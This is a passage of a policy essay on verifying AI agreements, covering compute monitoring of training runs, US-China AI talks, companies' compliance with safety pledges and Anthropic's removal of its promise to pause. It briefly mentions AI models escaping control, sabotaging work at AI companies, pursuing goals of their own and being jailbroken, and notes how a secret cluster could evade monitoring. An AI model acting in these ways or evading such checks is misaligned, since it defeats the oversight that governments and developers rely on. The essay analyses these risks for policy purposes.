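During the Cold War, both requirements affected what the superpowers could agree on. In early 1963, they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Daley recounts that the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were useful because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might spy. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests. It was a modest rule, and the superpowers largely obeyed it. Fallout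 decreased, which benefited public health, but the treaty did far less for disarmament, since both countries conducted more tests after 1963 than before.

The INF negotiations show that negotiators can sometimes design inspections that verify compliance without exposing other military secrets. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States asked for inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into the most sensitive American factories. In the second round, the United States asked for access to just one production site, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of any other missile. By then, Soviet leaders had decided that their generals were resisting inspections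 mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

The trade-off appears in negotiators' private documents as well as their speeches, which is good evidence that it mattered to them. The evidence is weaker on how often the trade-off prevents arms control, because Coe and Vaynman chose the cases and because governments that dislike an agreement for other reasons can use the risk of spying as an excuse. The cases are big, though, since the three arms races account for nearly 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries.

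### Weapons that look like civilian goods

How bad the trade-off is depends partly on the technology. Daley draws on work by Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, who classify technologies by how easily an observer can distinguish the military version from the civilian one, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Wide use matters because an inspector who examines something used everywhere will learn about much more than the weapon in question.

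Vaynman and Volpe applied this to 24 technologies. Some changed over time and count more than once, which makes 29 cases.

| | Military version easy to recognise | Military version hard to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. The superpowers reached agreements on both. | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Three led to agreements. |
| **Many uses** | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Agreements relied on spying or on restricted inspections. | 5 cases, including drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology. Only biotechnology led to a treaty, the one the Soviet Union broke. |

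States can accept close inspection even when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, as they have with nuclear technology. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 relies on international inspectors. West German officials worried in 1967 that the inspections would help Soviet industrial spies. But inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, and inspections also let West Germany show that it was not building a bomb.

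Anti-satellite weapons had no such advantage. The superpowers tried to limit them in three sets of talks between 1978 and 1989, all of which failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle, and the Americans, who called it a civilian vehicle, struggled to find a way to prove it would never attack a satellite. By then satellites also supported much of the American armed forces, so the US government thought inspections would reveal too much.

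The two theories explain one important case differently. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded eight years later without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe emphasise a change in how the Soviet Union deployed its missiles. In the early 1960s it launched military missiles and space rockets from similar pads, but by the end of the decade it was putting the missiles in underground silos, which satellites could easily identify. Both changes probably helped, and we can't tell from one case which mattered more.

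The table's numbers are also weaker evidence than they appear. The top left box contains only two cases. The researchers had to judge how recognisable each technology was while knowing which negotiations had succeeded. States may be reluctant to limit drones and cyber weapons simply because they find them so useful.

### Checking a limit on AI

AI seems to belong in the bottom right box, because the same software can help a chemist, a bank or an army, and copying it takes minutes. But training a large model is easier to see, because it takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity.

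A training run at the SB 53 threshold of 10^26 operations would occupy roughly 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, introduced in 2022, for three months if they ran at about 40% of their top speed. The chips would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as a fair-sized town. If the run were spread over a hundred sites, each would need about 320 chips and less than half a megawatt, though the sites would have to exchange a great deal of data.

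Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a certain size and let a joint technical body monitor it. The aim would be to give each side warning of what the other was doing, without limiting what either could build. Inspectors could identify large data centres and their power supplies, compare the number of chips with sales records, and require operators to keep logs that are hard to falsify. Chips might also produce cryptographic proof of how much work they had done without revealing the details.

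Much would remain hard to check, because a country could build a secret cluster or divide a training run among several companies. Better methods could also make the limit obsolete. If a new technique cut the computation needed for a dangerous ability by two-thirds, a developer could acquire that ability with a run far below the threshold. Models can also gain abilities after training when they use more computation for each answer. Monitoring would therefore measure an input to AI development without measuring how dangerous the resulting model was.

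The monitoring would also reveal a good deal about those being monitored. An inspector who knew how many chips a country had, how they were connected and when they were busy could work out how fast the country could mobilise its computing power, where its shortages were and which sites did secret government work. Even a series of simple reports could show the timing of a company's experiments. AI systems a few years from now might also be able to learn more from data that seems harmless today.

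Daley therefore doubts that better monitoring tools will make agreement easier. A government that fears spying will share less. Its rival then has more reason for doubt, and opponents of the agreement at home can use that doubt to demand closer inspection, which increases the fear of spying. AI can speed up this cycle because it helps inspectors both detect cheating and deduce secrets from the same data.

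Daley proposes monitoring that separates proof of compliance from other information, much as the INF sensor did at the missile factory. Researchers have reduced leaks of that other information in six narrowly defined checking tasks, but nobody has shown that the method would work against a determined government. Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral inspector who would report only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to believe that neither could infiltrate the inspectors, and Iraq's experience gives them reason to doubt that.

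*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build AI agents that refuse any instruction that would break a chosen treaty. This could reduce the need to monitor what each agent does, but other states would still have to check that a government was using these agents and had not kept others without this restriction in reserve.

Joint testing of verification methods would take time that AI negotiators may not have. Scientists from many countries spent two decades developing and testing ideas for monitoring nuclear tests that later became part of the system for verifying a complete test ban. Detection also has to be quick, because an inspector who discovers a banned training run after the developer has finished and copied the model can report the violation but can't undo it.

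A stricter limit could be harder or easier to check. A very low limit on training would cover runs small enough to fit in an ordinary data centre, so inspectors would have to visit many more buildings. But a halt to all large training runs, which some campaigners propose, would spare inspectors from deciding which runs were safe. They would still have to distinguish training from the everyday use of existing models, which can take place on the same chips. Similarly, Coe and Vaynman note that in the 1920s a ban on all motor vehicles would have been easier to verify than a ban on military ones, but no country would have accepted it.

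None of this makes countries want restraint if they don't already. Daley accepts that a country confident of gaining a decisive and lasting lead would have little reason to let its rival monitor it.

### What governments have agreed about AI

So far governments have avoided the verification problem by agreeing to very little that would need verifying. In November 2024 presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty and set up no checks. It committed the United States to almost nothing new, since the principle was already American policy. An outsider could not easily check whether either country was complying, because the evidence would be inside its most secret command systems.

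ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two countries agreed, after a summit in Washington in September 2026, to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They also planned regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline and quotes both governments' announcements. Neither announcement limits what anyone may build. In *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the two sides expect to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

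The channel has few specific terms that anyone could violate. Two months after the announcement, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

An undemanding agreement can still be useful when both sides want to avoid the same accident. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and their leaders used it during the 1967 Middle East war to explain their intentions to each other. A warning about AI is harder to send. A government that reports that one of its models has escaped control or attacked a network also reveals what the model can do and how badly its developer guarded it, so the trade-off between openness and security applies even to a hotline.

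After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This covers far more than the nuclear understanding of 2024, but "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a whole operation in advance. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety but doesn't specify them. It adds that the United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting.

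On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" that the country would pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. Most governments could accept the provisions on human oversight and beneficial uses without changing much. Independent checks could demand far more if they required China and the United States to let outsiders examine their most advanced models.

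## The White House and Seoul pledges: what AI companies did

AI companies have promised governments more than governments have promised each other. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple joined in July 2024.

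The companies agreed to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also agreed to reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-made pictures and sound, publish reports on their models, research harms to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer. Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out that the pledges did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

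The scope was also narrow. The July version covered only models more powerful than any already released, and the September version covered only models more powerful than the company's own best. On a strict reading, none of the promises applied to the release of a weaker model.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all sixteen companies. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions taken from the White House's wording, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored all 480 answers separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

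On average, the companies satisfied 53% of the questions. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. IBM scored 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50% each, and Cohere 43%. Five others scored between 37% and 47%, and Apple came last with 13%.

### Cheap promises and clear promises

If companies obey modest rules because the burden is small, they should score best on the least burdensome commitments. They should score best on the most precise ones if the main obstacle is confusion, as Chayes and Chayes would expect. Wang and colleagues did not rank the commitments by burden or precision, so the two rankings below are a judgement based on the wording. Burden includes money, delayed releases and lost secrets. Precision is how easily an outsider who knew all the facts could tell whether a company had kept the commitment.

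| Commitment | Average score | Cost (1 = cheapest) | Precision (1 = clearest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made pictures and sound | 92% | 5 | 2 |
| Publish reports on models | 64% | 1 | 4 |
| Research harms to society | 55% | 6 | 8 |
| Share information about risks | 53% | 3 | 6 |
| Test models for dangers | 35% | 7 | 5 |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 4 | 7 |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 2 | 1 |
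| Protect model weights | 17% | 8 | 3 |

(The study also gives 23% for protecting weights, a figure that credits Palantir with full marks.)

Cost predicts the scores better than precision does, but not well. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 (opposite orderings) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical orderings), is about 0.3 between low cost and score and about −0.2 between precision and score. The top row distorts both numbers, because half the companies got credit for marking pictures and sound although they have no models that make them. The eight companies that do have such models averaged 84%. Without that row, the correlations are about 0.5 for low cost and −0.5 for precision. With so few commitments, judging one or two of them differently would change these figures considerably.

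Companies scored worse on clear promises than on vague ones, probably because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step when a promise was loosely worded. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Comparisons within a single commitment give better evidence about how difficulty affects compliance. In each case, far more companies did the part that was easy or helped sales than the more demanding part. All sixteen companies joined a forum for sharing information, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. Every company described what its models could do, which is also good advertising, while only five published safety evaluations. Eight had outsiders test their models,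 but just two covered every danger on the White House's list.

However, a score based on public disclosure can miss private compliance. Companies had not promised to publish any evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting. A company that protected its weights well but disclosed nothing about it would have scored zero, and secrecy can be part of good security. Eleven companies scored zero on weights, including some that hardly build models, so the 17% is weak evidence of negligence.

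The score on rewards for reporting flaws was low, with eight companies scoring zero. Secrecy is a poor explanation, because a reward that nobody knows about attracts no reports. Cost doesn't explain much either, since these schemes are cheap to run. Perhaps companies avoid them because they bring in embarrassing reports.

Information sharing has changed since the study, but compliance is still hard to check when it happens in private. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, announced an agreement under which Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others would tell each other about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. In February 2026 it reported that members had successfully shared such information, but did not say which companies had done so or what they had shared.

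A selection effect makes it hard to tell what the White House pledges achieved. The first seven companies to sign scored an average of 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so OpenAI's 83% does not show that its pledge changed what it did.

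### Safety frameworks and the Paris deadline

The next set of pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, had a deadline. Sixteen companies accepted them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nine of those companies had also signed the White House pledges. The others were xAI, Mistral of France, Zhipu of China (now Z.ai), Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

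*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, committed each company to publishing a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. But companies chose their own thresholds and could change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

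Ten of the sixteen companies published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, which evaluates AI models. A METR web entry dated 8 February 2025, which METR may have edited since, names eight of them: Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. xAI's first version was a draft, and it published the final version in August 2025, six months late. Naver had published its framework in 2024, and Cohere published its own around the deadline.

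IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu still had nothing on METR's list in December 2025. Four more companies joined the commitments after the summit. Magic and Nvidia published frameworks, but 01.AI and Minimax did not.

This record is some evidence that companies follow modest rules. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so seven of the ten published their first one after promising to, several of them in the last days before the deadline. The selection effect does not easily explain that timing. The European Union was also drafting its own rules for AI models then, which may also have encouraged companies to publish. But four companies ignored a duty even though it would have taken only some weeks of staff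 time, and they faced no obvious penalty.

The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, judged the signatories more harshly that February, finding that most of them, including Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the promise. Publishing a document fulfills only one part of the promise, and the other parts depend on what the document contains.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These are demanding standards for a young industry, so low scores do not prove bad faith. But a company that copied the best existing framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so competitors have already promised much of what a typical framework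 lacks.

The frameworks tend to be vaguest where a firm promise would demand a lot of the company. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development, and several measure a model's risk against what competitors have released. None of the twelve companies scored 25% or higher on defining how much risk it would accept. This falls short of the Seoul commitments, under which outsiders or the company should be able to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. The scores are based on what companies have written, and a company may be more careful in practice than its framework requires.

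For the Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts graded nine companies on a scale from A to F, based on evidence collected up to early June 2026.

| Company | Signed in Seoul | Published a framework | Grade for framework | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C |
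| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D− | D− |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− | D− |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F |

Z.ai and Mistral, which signed but published nothing, have the same grades as Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which never signed. On this evidence, an outsider can learn nothing about how safe a company is from a signature without a framework. The grades come from an organisation that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and they measure how far each company is from the panel's ideal, not whether it broke its promises. An F for xAI therefore does not mean that it ignored the Seoul commitments altogether.

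Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all still publish safety frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute reports that all four have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own when a model approaches a danger threshold, in some cases by making the pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's revision of its policy is the best-known case. The companies have kept the easier part of the Seoul promise and loosened the strict part, which would have kept a dangerous model off the market. Critics of strict rules would predict this, because keeping the strict part could make a company lose the race.

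### Safety reports that came late

Companies that signed the White House commitments agreed to publish a report on every significant model release the commitments covered, including the results of safety tests. This should be one of the easiest promises to keep. The companies did not agree to a publication date, but a report is most useful when it comes out with the model, because customers and governments can then read it before they rely on the product. Between March and July 2025, three leading companies released important models without a report.

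Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, on 25 March 2025. It published the model card, a short report on the model's abilities and safety tests, on 16 April. Google said that the March release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. But by the end of March, anyone with a free account could use the model.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a safety report. It said it would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. In May it began posting safety test results for its models, including GPT-4.1, on a public web page.

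xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a model card on 20 August, six weeks later. It gave no public reason for the delay. One of its safety advisers, Dan Hendrycks, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. If so, publishing the results in July would have cost xAI little apart from any embarrassment they caused.

OpenAI's explanation has some basis, because the White House text exempts models weaker than the frontier and OpenAI already had stronger reasoning models. Google's is less convincing, since labelling a release experimental does not change what people can do with the model. xAI had not signed the White House pledge, but in Seoul it had agreed to report publicly on its models' capabilities and limits, though it did not say when it would do so.

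The promises were so loose that none of these companies clearly broke its word. Precision made little difference to the White House scores, but it would have helped here. With a deadline and a definition of "release", Google and xAI would have had to either publish a report or plainly violate the pledge. Timing also affects how hard the pledge is to keep. Writing up test results takes little effort, but holding back a finished model until the write-up is ready can put a company at a disadvantage if a rival is about to launch. California's SB 53 has since made publication at release a legal duty for the largest developers.

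Meta may be falling short of a newer promise in the same way. Its revised framework commits it to publish a description of how it intends each of its frontier models to behave. By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found no detailed description for Muse Spark, the Meta model it assessed.

### What a similar pledge did for the chemical industry

The AI pledges are too recent, and the evidence about them too patchy, to show whether signing makes a company safer. A safety programme in the American chemical industry has a longer record. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989, the industry's main trade association created the programme, called Responsible Care, and required every member to adopt it.

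Responsible Care had six codes covering more than 100 management practices. Members had to have a programme for reducing waste, for example, but the codes didn't set how much waste to cut. Members assessed their own progress. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in Responsible Care's first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

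King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether self-regulation worked. American law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, whether or not they belong to a self-regulation programme. King and Lenox used these reports from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant its size in the same industry.

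The firms that joined were already dirtier than comparable firms, and they then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant. But that method provides little evidence here, because it relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They were therefore cautious about claiming that membership did harm, but more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

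The industry's toxic emissions meanwhile fell by nearly half, which alone could have made the pledge look successful. King and Lenox suggest that membership instead partly shielded careless firms, by making them look like careful ones and perhaps by directing public pressure at non-members.

Later estimates, designed to correct for the kind of firm that joins, are worse for the programme on pollution, putting toxic emissions at members' plants about 16% above those at similar plants outside it. The estimates are favourable on accidents, with between 0.7 and 3 fewer a year for every 100 plants, depending on the method. This difference would make sense if firms follow the parts of a pledge that benefit them, since an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, whereas pollution mostly harms other people. AI companies may likewise keep the parts of their pledges that protect their own business.

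King and Lenox thought that Responsible Care might have needed informed outsiders with the power to impose penalties. They compared it with the American nuclear power industry's safety association, which twice gave its assessments of a plant to the government regulator. In one of those cases, the regulator inspected the plant and shut it down.

The chemical association later adopted half of this idea by requiring members, from 2005, to have an outside body certify that they were following the programme. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no detectable effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants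 over the same years. If a code requires only a programme for reducing waste, an auditor can certify the programme even if the waste stays the same. An audit of an AI company's framework would have the same weakness if the framework didn't specify how much risk was too much.

These studies were possible only because the law made members and non-members report the same emissions in the same way. AI companies choose most of their own safety tests and decide how to describe the results, so nobody can yet compare signatories with other developers as King and Lenox compared chemical plants.

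## Anthropic's promise to pause and its removal

Eight months before the Seoul summit, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework by any AI developer. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company publicly promised not to build or release any model that could cause a catastrophe unless its protections kept the risk acceptable.

The policy paired capability thresholds with protections, which Anthropic grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). For example, a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a biological weapon needed ASL-3 protections, such as software that screens conversations for dangerous requests and better defences against theft of the model's weights. If a model was about to reach a threshold before the protections were ready, Anthropic promised to pause until they were. This was an ideal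 norm because Anthropic worked out what would keep the risk acceptable without first asking whether it could do that in time.

The promise had an escape clause from the beginning. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, traces the clause's history. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the clause so that it could lower its protections if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In that case Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate.

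Hardly any race would meet the 2023 condition, but a single careless rival near the front would meet the 2024 one. The change therefore made the promise much weaker 16 months before Anthropic dropped it.

Anthropic took the policy's smaller duties fairly seriously. In a review of the policy's first year, it admitted several lapses, including a round of tests finished three days late. It judged that none of the lapses had created much risk. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic never put its promise to pause into practice, because it never declared that a model had crossed a threshold without the required protections.

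One threshold in Anthropic's policy was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write a full case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy with one that had neither the threshold nor the promise to pause.

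### What replaced the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the removal of the promise to pause as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

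The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every leading developer should do.

| What a model could do | What Anthropic promises alone | What Anthropic recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
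| Help expert teams make far deadlier weapons of this kind | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses | The same argument for well-resourced teams, probably with security against state thieves |
| Sabotage important work at an AI company or a government | Describe the risk and its monitoring in public reports | A strong argument that the model will not do this |
| Automate AI research | Pursue security research, log and analyse its own development work, test its models' behaviour, and report the results | Strong arguments that top states, malicious insiders and the model itself will not cause a catastrophe |

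Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard in the first and third rows. The gap between the two columns is widest in the last row, where a strict rule would matter most because the danger is greatest. There, Anthropic says it cannot guarantee how safe such advanced AI will be. However, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place.

Two new kinds of document are meant to make up for the removed promise. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for security and other protections, which Anthropic says are not "hard commitments". Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the dangers of Anthropic's public models and its riskiest internal ones, and explain whether the benefits justify those dangers.

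The policy also covers the case where Anthropic thinks the industry is imposing a high level of risk but goes ahead anyway, partly because rivals would create much of that risk without it. Anthropic does not have to stop in this case, but it must explain in a report how its models and protections compare with its rivals' and what it has done to encourage regulation. The report must be approved by Anthropic's board and by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

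Anthropic amended the policy four times between April and July 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes all the changes. Some strengthen outside oversight. The Trust can now demand an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic also stated more clearly that it may pause even when the policy does not require it.

Other amendments changed when the strictest duties begin. Under the July wording, a model crosses the threshold for automated research only if AI tools have made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been and the overall pace is also speeding up. This makes the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic says it wants to identify the start of rapid self-improvement and has found this hard to define. The July version also lets Anthropic limit fully unredacted reports to about 200 employees, where previously all staff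 with ordinary clearance could read them.

### Why Karnofsky wanted achievable targets

Holden Karnofsky helped METR devise policies of this kind in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. He says a large voluntary pause was never a main goal. He wanted the policies to push companies to work urgently on protections, to test practices that governments might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. None of these goals depended on an unbreakable promise, but he regrets that the original policy gave such a strong impression of being one.

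His standard for a good rule is "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain". He thinks preventing catastrophe matters more than profits, but he worries that rules that hurt a company's business a lot for a small gain in safety will provoke a backlash and discredit the whole effort.

Karnofsky's best example is protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help. Researchers had to invent better screening software, and engineers had to build it into Anthropic's products and keep it cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests it blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that companies reselling the models used the same protections. Most of these people had other priorities. The policy gave them a common target, and an officer with authority over the policy kept track of their decisions.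 He believes that Anthropic would not otherwise have become as resistant to jailbreaks as it did, though he is unsure whether the result justified the effort.

Security went less well. The policy led Anthropic to hire and build more, but staff disagreed about whether ASL-3 security meant something achievable but not very ambitious or something out of reach. Much of the effort went into a few measures, such as limiting how fast data could leave the company's servers, and Karnofsky is not sure these were the best use of it.

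The policy's next levels were harder to meet. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the higher thresholds within two years, and staff understood the policy to require protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without a pause, possibly for years, or restrictions tight enough to have much the same effect. He cites RAND, a research organisation, which has said that its highest level of security for model weights is not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

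This gave staff a reason to argue that a model had not crossed a threshold, or that weak protections met the standard. A rule that developers cannot meet can produce perfect compliance on paper while distorting the measurements it depends on. The February statement about Opus 4.6 is consistent with this, because Anthropic was making a subjective judgement about a threshold with burdensome consequences, but it does not show that those consequences influenced the judgement.

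Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would have persuaded anyone else. Anthropic adopted ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial and much other work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He concludes that there is no clear point at which a company can both recognise a danger and prove it to others. If Anthropic had paused while the evidence was still unclear, he thinks it would have looked "deluded and over-alarmist", and its rivals would have found it easier to recruit staff and raise money. A company in the lead also has more credibility when it proposes that everyone slow down.

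He accepts that a pause by Anthropic alone might be right in some future situation, but he does not think anyone can specify that situation well enough in advance to promise to pause.

Much of this depends on his premise that risk falls gradually as companies put in more effort. If it does, a half-met target still does some good, as in the example where the ten developers' precautions added up. But if precautions achieve nothing until they reach a high level, a company that meets a series of easier targets may be no safer at the end. Security against states seems closer to the second case, since a spy agency needs to steal the weights only once. Protection against jailbreaks is closer to the first, because each improvement stops some attackers.

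Karnofsky also denies that the current race is a prisoner's dilemma. He says some companies close behind the leaders would treat another developer's pause as an opportunity, not a warning. That alone does not refute the comparison, because players in a prisoner's dilemma also exploit a careful rival. His point is stronger if those companies don't want joint restraint at all. In the earlier example of developers A and B, a developer that believed the risk to be zero would expect 50 whether both took care or both cut corners, so it would gain nothing from a deal.

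This goes further than the policy's own explanation. In a collective action problem, the companies share an interest in restraint but can't trust each other to act on it, and promises can help. If some of them have no such interest, only outside force will make them slow down.

### What critics say Anthropic gave up

Oliver Habryka, who runs a nonprofit that hosts much of the online debate about AI safety, argues that the old policy never committed Anthropic to anything. A promise has to constrain people even after they change their minds. Anthropic's leaders could rewrite the policy if they thought a pause unwise, so Anthropic would pause only if they still wanted to.

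Karnofsky answers that revising the policy was much harder than that. He began arguing for the change in February 2025, and it took a year. He thinks there should be some resistance to changes, though less than he met. A year is a real delay in this industry, but the resistance was internal, and outsiders had no say. The Mine Ban Treaty makes members wait six months to leave, whereas Anthropic's current policy requires board approval for a change but lets the company publish it on the day it takes effect.

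Amodei's later position has the same weakness. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. That statement may be sincere, but it depends entirely on what the company's leaders believe.

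People also relied on the promise. Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens, and that he should hold the company to it. Another critic says that people chose careers partly because of the promise. Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom, and that his own writing always presented these policies as a route to regulation and discussed escape clauses. His 2024 report for the Carnegie Endowment did include an escape clause. Habryka accepts that Karnofsky was consistent, and directs the complaint at Karnofsky's colleagues.

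Williams and Freund largely support the critics on this point. They say that Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and did not correct it. Some critics also point out that Anthropic's leaders stood to become extremely rich when it went public, as did Karnofsky, who is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. This is a good reason not to let the company alone decide when safety has become too expensive, though it does not refute Karnofsky's argument.

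Habryka's larger complaint is that the promise displaced work on what he wanted, which was laws that slowed AI development directly. In 2023, people worried about AI had to choose between seeking such laws and working on tests and conditional promises. He estimates that about 60% of the field's talent and money went to tests and promises, although others in the field think this is too high. If the promises were never binding, that effort achieved less than its supporters expected. Karnofsky thinks the campaign for an immediate pause has fared even worse, since he has seen almost no political appetite for one.

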